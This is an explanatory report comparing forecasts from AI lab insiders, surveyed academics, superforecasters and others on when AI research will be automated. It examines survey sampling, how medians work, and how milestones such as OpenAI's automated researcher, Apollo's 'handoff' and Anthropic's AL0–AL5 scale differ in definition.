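# Why AI lab insiders expect automated AI research sooner than surveyed academics do

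## Who forecasts the automation of AI research, and how

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models. It consists of choosing what to try, designing and coding experiments, running them and analysing the results. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ thousands of people to do it. Many of those people expect AI systems to do most or all of this work within a few years. Published AI researchers, most of whom work at universities, usually give later dates in surveys. To explain that gap, it helps to know what the work consists of, whom the surveys reach, and what a forecast such as "2045" means.

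### From an idea to a training run

In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that a model would get better at mathematics if it were trained on easy problems before hard ones, instead of in random order as it is now. Colleagues have dozens of other ideas that need the same chips, so somebody has to judge whether this one is worth testing. If it is, the researcher designs an experiment that uses a set of questions to compare two small models, identical except for the order of their training problems. An engineer writes and debugs the code, prepares the data, spreads the job over many machines and watches for crashes.

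The model that saw easy problems first scores two points higher. That could be luck, or the effect could disappear in a model a thousand times larger, so the team repeats the test at a few larger sizes. If the gain holds, the change goes into the recipe for the company's next big model, along with many others that passed the same test. The final training run can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and people have to watch it throughout and step in when something goes wrong.

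*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: finding and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the tasks by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and look for bugs and efficiency gains. AI systems have so far taken over much more of the engineers' work than the scientists'. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people kept a large advantage in choosing goals. Full automation of AI R&D, the milestone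 behind most of the dispute, means that AI systems do all of this work, including choosing goals, without needing human researchers.

### The people who forecast

Lab insiders are current employees of the companies that train the most capable models. Most of what the public knows about their expectations comes from those who choose to speak, in interviews, essays and company announcements. For instance, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic predicts that AI progress will speed up in the coming years, but gives no date or probability. Other statements mix forecasts with plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. Toner and colleagues describe such a system by March 2028 as a goal that OpenAI has announced, whereas *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that OpenAI's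 chief executive, Sam Altman, expects one by 2028. The difference matters because a company can set itself a goal that it has only an even chance of meeting.

Interviews give a closer view of ordinary staff's reasoning, but they cover few people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and nine at universities. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through the literature on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal networks and the recommendations of earlier participants. Recruiting this way favors people who have published on the subject or are thought to have a view on it, so the sample is not a cross-section of the profession, and Field, Douglas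 and Krueger don't claim that it is.

Four more of the 25 were former insiders, people who had left a frontier company. They know how a lab runs but no longer see its newest models or receive a salary from it. For both reasons, their forecasts are worth separating from those of current staff, which few surveys do.

The academics in these surveys come from lists of published authors. The survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) went out in October 2023 to people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues; the 2016 and 2022 editions had covered only two of them, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of those two conferences, including some in industry, and compared those who replied with those who did not. Those who replied were more likely to work in academia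 and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, chose experts by name and invited them to answer questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The first three rounds drew 339 participants: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel's median "expert" forecast therefore partly reflects the views of economists and think-tank staff. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see individuals change their minds, which it couldn't do by surveying a new sample every few years.

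People at leading AI labs were also scarce here, making up 18% of those the institute invited and 8% of those who responded. To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave the lab staff who responded more weight, raising their share to 16%. They report that this did not substantially change any result. The weighting assumes that the insiders who answered think like those who did not, which nobody can check from the replies alone.

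Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. Most of the 60 on the panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert. But their record comes mainly from forecasting world politics, which doesn't by itself show that they are as good at forecasting AI.

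Users of forecasting platforms select themselves. On most platforms, anyone can register, choose which questions to answer and revise their answers later. Participants in online surveys with open recruitment also select themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter about AI. Most participants were early in their careers, and they tended to expect advanced AI early and to think the risk of catastrophe was high. Subscribers to a newsletter about AI progress probably expect more progress than other people do.

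These groups overlap, and people within each group disagree. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has co-authors from AI labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, and from universities, including Andrew Barto and Dawn Song. The paper says that AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it.

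### How to read a forecast

A forecaster can give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 25% chance by 2039, or a median year, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Surveys differ in whether they ask for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. This choice can affect the answers, because they shift with the framing of a question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency of respondents to answer close to a number they have just seen.

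To get a group median, the surveyor puts everyone's median years in order and takes the middle one. Suppose three invented forecasters give these chances that full automation of AI R&D arrives by the end of each year:

| Forecaster | By 2028 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 85% | 95% | 2028 |
| Bruno | 10% | 30% | 50% | 2045 |
| Carla | 1% | 3% | 10% | 2090 |

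The group's median forecast is 2045, but only Bruno believes it. Ada thinks AI research will almost certainly be automated by then, and Carla thinks it almost certainly won't be. The median would be the same if the three had answered 2044, 2045 and 2046, or if Carla had answered 2300 instead of 2090.

In his own row, Bruno names 2045 but also gives full automation a 10% chance of arriving by 2028. Perhaps he thinks there is a one in ten chance that present methods are enough, given more computing power, and otherwise expects the field to need an idea that nobody has had yet. That would explain why his probability is spread over decades, with 10 points by 2028, 20 more by 2035, another 20 by 2045, and the remaining half later.

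This affects any comparison between insiders and academics. An insider who says that full automation "could" arrive by 2028 may also mean a 10% chance, in which case the insider and Bruno agree about 2028. Comparing one's "could" with the other's median would make them appear to disagree by 17 years. Real panels contain both uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and differences between experts. Across the questions on which Murphy and colleagues let people express uncertainty, the first accounted for 49% of the total variation and the second for 51%.

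A conditional median is the year by which an event has an even chance of happening, assuming some condition holds, such as that the event happens before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly an AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work, at a comparable cost. That milestone differs from automated AI R&D, but the same arithmetic applies. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 answers happens around 2057 or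 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional median. This calculation is approximate because it treats the panel's separate medians as the answers of one typical person.

Many forecasters also rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means the model succeeds about four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, though it may finish them far sooner. Anthropic quotes METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for the same model, which is higher because it uses METR's usual, more lenient success rate of 50%.

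### Why the date matters

Automating AI R&D could change how fast AI improves, because better AI systems would make better researchers, which would build better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches human experts at this work at today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether progress would then accelerate depends on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but each improvement also enlarges the automated workforce. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growth of the workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1.

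Central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at that level, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and the time training runs take. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats dramatic acceleration as one plausible course to 2030, alongside a slowdown and a continuation of present rates.

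Even the possibility makes the date matter in practice. Toner and colleagues warn that faster, more automated research would make it harder for people to follow what the systems are doing and leave them less time to respond, and that much of it could happen out of sight inside companies. Legal and institutional safeguards take years to build, so a government can wait for better evidence if it expects automated research in 2045, but has to start now if it expects it in 2028.

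### Candidate explanations for the gap

Researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had noticed the split and offered some of the proposed explanations. Insiders and academics may mean different things by "automation", or may picture different work, since research at a lab differs from research at a university. Insiders see models that their companies have not released. They also use AI tools all day on the tasks in question, which may persuade them that the remaining steps are short. Insiders may extrapolate trends, while academics look for bottlenecks that would stop those trends. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to join labs, and each workplace may then reinforce its own outlook. The companies also need investors, which gives them a commercial reason to promise major advances soon.

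## How large the gap is

Survey researchers seldom ask when AI systems will do all of AI research. They ask about related milestones, such as machines that beat people at every task or an AI that can do nearly any desk job, and the heads of AI companies use still other terms. Any comparison of dates therefore mixes real disagreement with differences in what is being predicted. The dates are still the best available measure of the gap, and they show that forecasts don't divide neatly between companies and universities.

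### What published authors expected in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, produced a date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those tasks include wiring a house as well as writing code. The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 published researchers between 5 and 24 October 2023, and 1,714 of them gave dates for this milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the results, appeared in a journal two years later. Respondents were told to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

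Every respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Unlike the group median described earlier, an average like this can be pulled up by a few high answers. If Ada, Bruno and Carla had taken part, their average chance of automation by 2028 would be about 20%, mostly because Ada gave 50%. Similarly, the 10% average for 2027 could come from one author in five giving even odds and the rest giving zero, so the typical author didn't necessarily see a one in ten chance. Since the answers varied widely, some published authors probably expected this milestone about as soon as lab leaders do.

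The date has also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, and then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. It depends heavily on wording too. Another group in the 2023 survey, asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, gave 2116.

AI Impacts has since run a 2024 round of the survey, and its summary is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The 2047 date is best treated as a record of what the field expected in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

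Respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI system could fine-tune an open-source language model on its own, which is a small piece of AI R&D. They expected automation of the AI researcher's whole job much later, among the last milestones on the list, along with the surgeon's. But that forecast had moved earlier since 2016, while the forecasts for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople had moved later.

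Respondents also assessed the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. So the surveyed academics, as a group, don't dismiss the feedback loop that many insiders describe, but they mostly expect it to start later.

### The expert panel in 2026

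The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more recent survey. In its first three rounds, 41 of the 76 computer scientists were professors, most of them at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the 76 industry participants worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful desk tasks. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both groups gave an 80% chance that it would come before 2100.

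That three-year difference is small compared with the typical expert's own uncertainty, which spans decades. But it is unusual for superforecasters to expect faster progress than experts. In the panel's first three rounds, superforecasters predicted less progress in 86% of the cases where the two groups differed.

The panel expected much faster progress in software. The median expert thought an AI model had an even chance of reaching an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The typical expert therefore expected about twenty years between an AI that can reliably do a day's programming and one that can do nearly all desk work. Anyone who expects automated AI research by 2028 has to believe either that it requires much less than AGI or that the gap will be shorter than twenty years.

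The panel's expectations of AI have risen slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

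LEAP also ran a round on AI R&D in November and December 2025. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover signs of automation but include no date for its completion. For instance, the institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. A company that small could hardly be worth so much unless software did most of its work. The median expert said 2032 and the median superforecaster 2033, and both gave a 5% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

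METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) is a more direct attempt to measure the gap, but its sample is tiny. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much automated AI R&D would speed up progress, given various hypothetical developments. Their answers can show what the arguments are about, but eighteen people are too few to establish how far apart two professions are.

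### Earlier dates from outside the labs

Some people outside AI companies also give early dates. In February 2026, the organisers of the upcoming Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees, whom they describe as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* summarises the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest answer was 2045, two years before the 2023 authors' date.

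Their demanding definition of AGI required it to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, and that includes a good deal of manual work. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of robots. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

Selection effects tilt this group toward early dates. As a commenter on the survey pointed out, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to find AI safety pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in the field. The survey is therefore a poor guide to expert opinion in general, but it does show that people can expect such dates without working at a frontier lab.

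Forecasting platforms give similar years. On Metaculus, a public platform, about 1,800 people have answered Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In late October 2025, the community's estimate was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The estimate was nine months earlier, September 2032, in a copy of the page saved on 15 March 2026 by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

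Half of the participants in the online survey that Epoch AI examined expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. In the 2023 authors' survey, the 50% date for a milestone with the same name was 17 years later, so much of the difference must come from who answered.

### The forecasts side by side

The table below is ordered roughly from the earliest date to the latest. The first three rows are public statements or goals, and the rest are group forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, includes the Amodei and Hassabis statements among the quotations it compares with the panel's answers.

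| Who | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 (statement) |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (goal) |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all the cognitive capabilities of humans | 2030 to 2035, "possibly the lower end" (statement) |
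| Metaculus users | March 2026 | First general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced | September 2032 (community estimate) |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all desk occupations | 2047, if before 2100 (median) |
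| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 (50% point of the averaged forecast) |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Same as for LEAP superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 (median) |

The lab leaders' dates are 12 to 24 years earlier than those of the authors and LEAP experts, depending on which two rows one compares. Since lab leaders rarely attach a probability to their statements, the rows with probabilities are safer to compare. The median safety leader gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. For the median LEAP expert, the overall chance was only 20% by 2039, six years later. That is a quarter of the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century.

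The two definitions of AGI probably don't explain the whole gap between the safety leaders' date and the panel's. The safety leaders' AGI has to do most physical jobs and the panel's has to outdo nine in ten professionals, so each definition should push its own group's date later. But none of the group forecasts in the table is for AI R&D alone, and AI systems might automate AI R&D well before they can do every desk job, let alone every job.

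### Company staff and everyone else

If working in the AI industry made people expect much faster progress, LEAP should show it, because its industry professionals and computer scientists answer the same questions. Using the first three rounds, the institute compared four groups of experts (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals) in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the four groups largely expect similar futures.

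That result deserves some weight, but it doesn't show that lab insiders agree with professors. Only about a quarter of the panel's industry members worked at one of the five leading companies, so a strong view among them might not show up in the group's median. With 76 people in a group, moderate differences can also fail to reach statistical significance. And the questions covered topics such as drug sales, electricity use and self-driving taxis, on which working at a lab may not affect people's views.

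One question in the first round addressed the dispute more directly. The institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that writes good literature reviews and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

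Readers on the EA Forum, where the institute had posted the announcement, objected that the panel hadn't given that probability. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An answer of 50% for the rapid scenario doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of progress that everyone would call rapid. One forecaster might give that answer because they are certain that progress will land between two scenarios and split the panel evenly. Another might give it because they see an even chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario or that nobody will.

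In December 2025, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge the rapid scenario the closest match. One of the report's authors defended the general method of asking forecasters to predict a panel's later judgement, on the grounds that it lets researchers reward accuracy on questions with no official answer, but accepted that the report had to explain the method.

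A second objection was that respondents could not choose anything slower than the slow scenario, which itself assumed considerable progress from 2025. The author replied that "best match" also covered outcomes with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Their view now seems reasonable for software, since by mid-2026 Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least twice the length of the jobs in the slow scenario.

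Both objections make the 23% a less reliable measure of how likely experts think rapid progress is. They matter less for comparisons between groups, because everyone answered the same flawed question.

In a separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios and made a greater effort to reach people at AI companies. They surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. To recruit industry staff, they listed companies by the computing power behind their models, their models' scores on a public leaderboard and the money they had raised, then picked research and engineering staff at random within each company. Participants gave probabilities for the three scenarios. Experts earned $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average.

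The final sample contained 27 people from industry, 25 policy researchers and 69 economists. The main results combine the first two groups as "AI experts", so they give no separate figure for people from industry. An appendix compares the answers with those of LEAP members, who took a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The next table shows each group's median probability for the rapid scenario by 2030, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

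| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 15% (5–20%) | 23% (12–30%) |
| Computer scientists | not included | 15% (10–25%) |
| Economists | 10% (7–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) |
| General public | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

In the first column, the AI experts' figure was five points higher than the economists' and four points lower than the public's. The AI experts disagreed much more among themselves, especially about the slow scenario, where the middle half of their estimates ranged from 17% to 60%. Karger and colleagues list among their main findings that differences between groups are small compared with differences within them. The results also depended on which members of a profession took part, and perhaps on when they took part. The median economist in LEAP gave the rapid scenario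 twice the probability that the median economist in the other sample did.

The only hint of the expected pattern is in the second column, where LEAP's industry and policy members gave the rapid scenario 23%, eight points more than its computer scientists did. The figures don't separate company staff from policy researchers, so either group may account for the difference. Even if company staff do, eight points is modest compared with the gap between 2027 and 2047.

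The groups differed more on how rapid progress would affect the economy. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert expects the US economy to be growing by 5.3% a year around 2050, while the median economist expects 3.5%. Which scenario comes true accounts for only about 4% of the total variation in AI experts' growth forecasts for that period. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement among forecasters about the effects of a given scenario and from each forecaster's own uncertainty about them. So an economist who disagrees with Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years may still have similar views to his on how fast AI will improve.

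### Between whom the gap lies

These results suggest that people in AI companies do not share one early date. If the AI experts in both samples had agreed with Amodei that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027, most should have given the rapid scenario a probability well above 50%. But three quarters gave it 20% or less in one sample, and 30% or less in the other. A large part of the gap is therefore between a few prominent people at the labs and everyone else, including many who work in the same industry.

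This doesn't settle the matter, partly because the rapid scenario requires far more than automated AI research. A researcher at OpenAI could expect AI systems to run the company's experiments by 2028 and still doubt that robots will be useful in any home by 2030. That person would give the rapid scenario a low probability and would look like a sceptic in these tables.

The other problem is who replied. Karger and colleagues defined AI industry professionals as people who develop frontier models or build tools that apply them, so their 27 industry participants need not all be lab insiders. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to industry staff, some of them duplicates, and 30 people finished the survey, roughly one for every 74 invitations. Engineers who believe that the next two years will decide the future of AI are probably less willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire,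 even at $100 an hour. If so, the missing forecasts would tend to be those with early dates. The researchers didn't reweight the industry group to correct for non-response, as they did for economists, and they caution that its results describe only the people who took part.

No survey provides a median forecast from a large random sample of researchers at the frontier labs, the most relevant group. The surveys cover published authors well and superforecasters reasonably well, but they include only small numbers of staff from the wider AI industry.

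## What counts as automating AI research

The lab leaders' dates and the published authors' dates differ partly because they are for different events. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a system that does AI research under human supervision. The published authors' date of 2047 is for machines that outdo people at every task, including physical ones. Someone could believe both dates without contradiction. Going through the milestones roughly from weakest to strongest helps show how much of the gap this explains. The important details of each milestone are what people would still be doing, whether the AI has to be affordable, and whether anybody has to be using it.

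### From helping researchers to replacing everyone

The easiest milestone to reach is AI that contributes meaningfully to developing frontier models. Toner and colleagues use about the lowest possible threshold, counting any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D as automation. By that standard, automation began years ago with tools that completed lines of code, and some observers think today's systems are only an extension of those tools.

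OpenAI defines its automated research intern more specifically, as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached this goal on schedule. People still choose and define the tasks. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows for this, since human interns need correcting too. But it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may get, so whether OpenAI's goal counts as a good forecast depends partly on how strictly one reads it.

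OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The announcement doesn't say how closely people would supervise it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. A system would fit the company's wording even if a research director chose its question on Monday and judged its results on Friday. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. They could keep doing all of this after March 2028, and the company could still say that it had met its goal.

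The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company building frontier models. People would still choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. *AI 2027* dated a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). In that scenario, superhuman coders arrive before AI automates the rest of AI R&D.

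It isn't clear whether the automated coder is easier or harder to reach than OpenAI's automated AI researcher. The coder does a narrower kind of work but must be able to do all of it. A system might complete many small research projects by itself but still need an engineer when a training run crashes in an unfamiliar way, in which case the automated researcher would come first.

Full automation of AI R&D also includes choosing what to pursue, so the research no longer needs human researchers. Anthropic similarly defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it hasn't reached that point. OpenAI uses the term more loosely. In a statement quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), it says recursive self-improvement could happen "even while people remain involved". The two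 companies could therefore have equally capable systems and announce recursive self-improvement years apart.

Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research, define an even stricter endpoint, which they call the handoff. They divide AI R&D into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions, which includes authorising steps such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. The handoff is complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three without people. Suppose AI systems could do all three by 2032, but the law required a named person to approve each large training run. Full automation of AI R&D would have arrived, because the research wouldn't need that person, but the handoff would be incomplete while the law stood.

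Pistillo and colleagues also apply a date for one milestone to another. They write that frontier companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, and one of the two sources they cite is OpenAI's announcement of its March 2028 goal. But that goal is a supervised system, and by Apollo's definition the handoff is unfinished while the system is supervised. Anyone who read only the summary would think OpenAI expected a much more extreme milestone than the one it had announced.

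The other two milestones come from the 2023 Expert Survey and cover much more than AI research. High-level machine intelligence means that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour means that they could do so for every occupation. Both depend on what is feasible, so they could be reached while most people still had jobs.

| Milestone | What people still do | Does cost count? | Ability or actual use? |
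|---|---|---|---|
| AI that contributes meaningfully to frontier development | Most of the research, with AI's help | No set price | Use |
| Automated research intern | Choose and define tasks, direct the work, step in when it goes wrong | No set price | Ability, which OpenAI judges from its own use |
| Automated AI researcher | Supervise, to an unstated degree | No set price | Ability |
| Automated coder | Choose experiments, interpret results, set directions | Only in that it must be practical to replace the coders | Ability |
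| Full automation of AI R&D | Nothing that the research needs | No set price | Ability |
| Every task | Nothing that machines couldn't do better and more cheaply | Yes | Ability |
| Every occupation | Nothing that machines couldn't do better and more cheaply | Yes | Ability |

If a definition ignores price, an AI that could replace a top research scientist but cost a hundred times as much to run would count as full automation, even though hardly anything would change. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post on an online forum, includes price in its milestones and leaves out autonomy. It rates an AI by how much it speeds up research labour. An AI provides a fivefold acceleration if it is as useful to a company as having all its employees work five times as fast, when the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. Research as a whole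 would speed up by less than five times, because experiments also need chips, which wouldn't get any faster.

By this kind of measure, AI can have a large effect on research while people remain in charge of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly AI that helps researchers, though with substantial uncertainty. It found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If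 the assessment is right, people could correctly say both that AI is transforming AI research at Anthropic and that it is nowhere near replacing the researchers there.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Most of these milestones are single points, which makes it hard to tell how far along a company is. Epoch AI proposed a finer measure in June 2026. Following the model of O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, it listed more than sixty tasks that staff at a frontier company perform. They fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Pistillo and colleagues label these steps AL0 to AL5.

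| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do the whole task |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing a draft |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and checks everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
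| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

In the earlier example, a researcher wants to know whether a model learns mathematics better from easy problems first. At AL3, the researcher has the AI write a script that sorts the problems by difficulty, checks the script, asks for the code that trains the two small models, and decides what to do when the results look odd. At AL4, the researcher asks whether the order of the problems matters and receives a finished comparison. The researcher may notice that the two models also differed in some other setting, and send the work back. At AL5, the AI produces the comparison without that kind of supervision, and the team can build on it directly.

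Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) applies this scale to the company's own work. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work as of August, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" (AL3) or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that the company measured, so more than 64% was at AL3.

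A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and people who watched it understandably expect the rest to follow soon. But the figure is less reliable than it looks, because a company is rating work done with its own product, and Epoch AI calls even its own ratings quite subjective. The difference between AL3 and AL4 also depends partly on how closely a person directs the AI, which can change because the model has improved or because staff have become more willing to let it work with less direction. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures.

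The word "leads" can also suggest much more than AL4 requires. At AL4, a person still makes the request and approves the result, and the task may be routine. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, an article for the trade publication SiliconANGLE, describes the shift from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The executive summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* similarly overstates the 26%, taking it to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. The body of the report describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff and says that people still control deployment.

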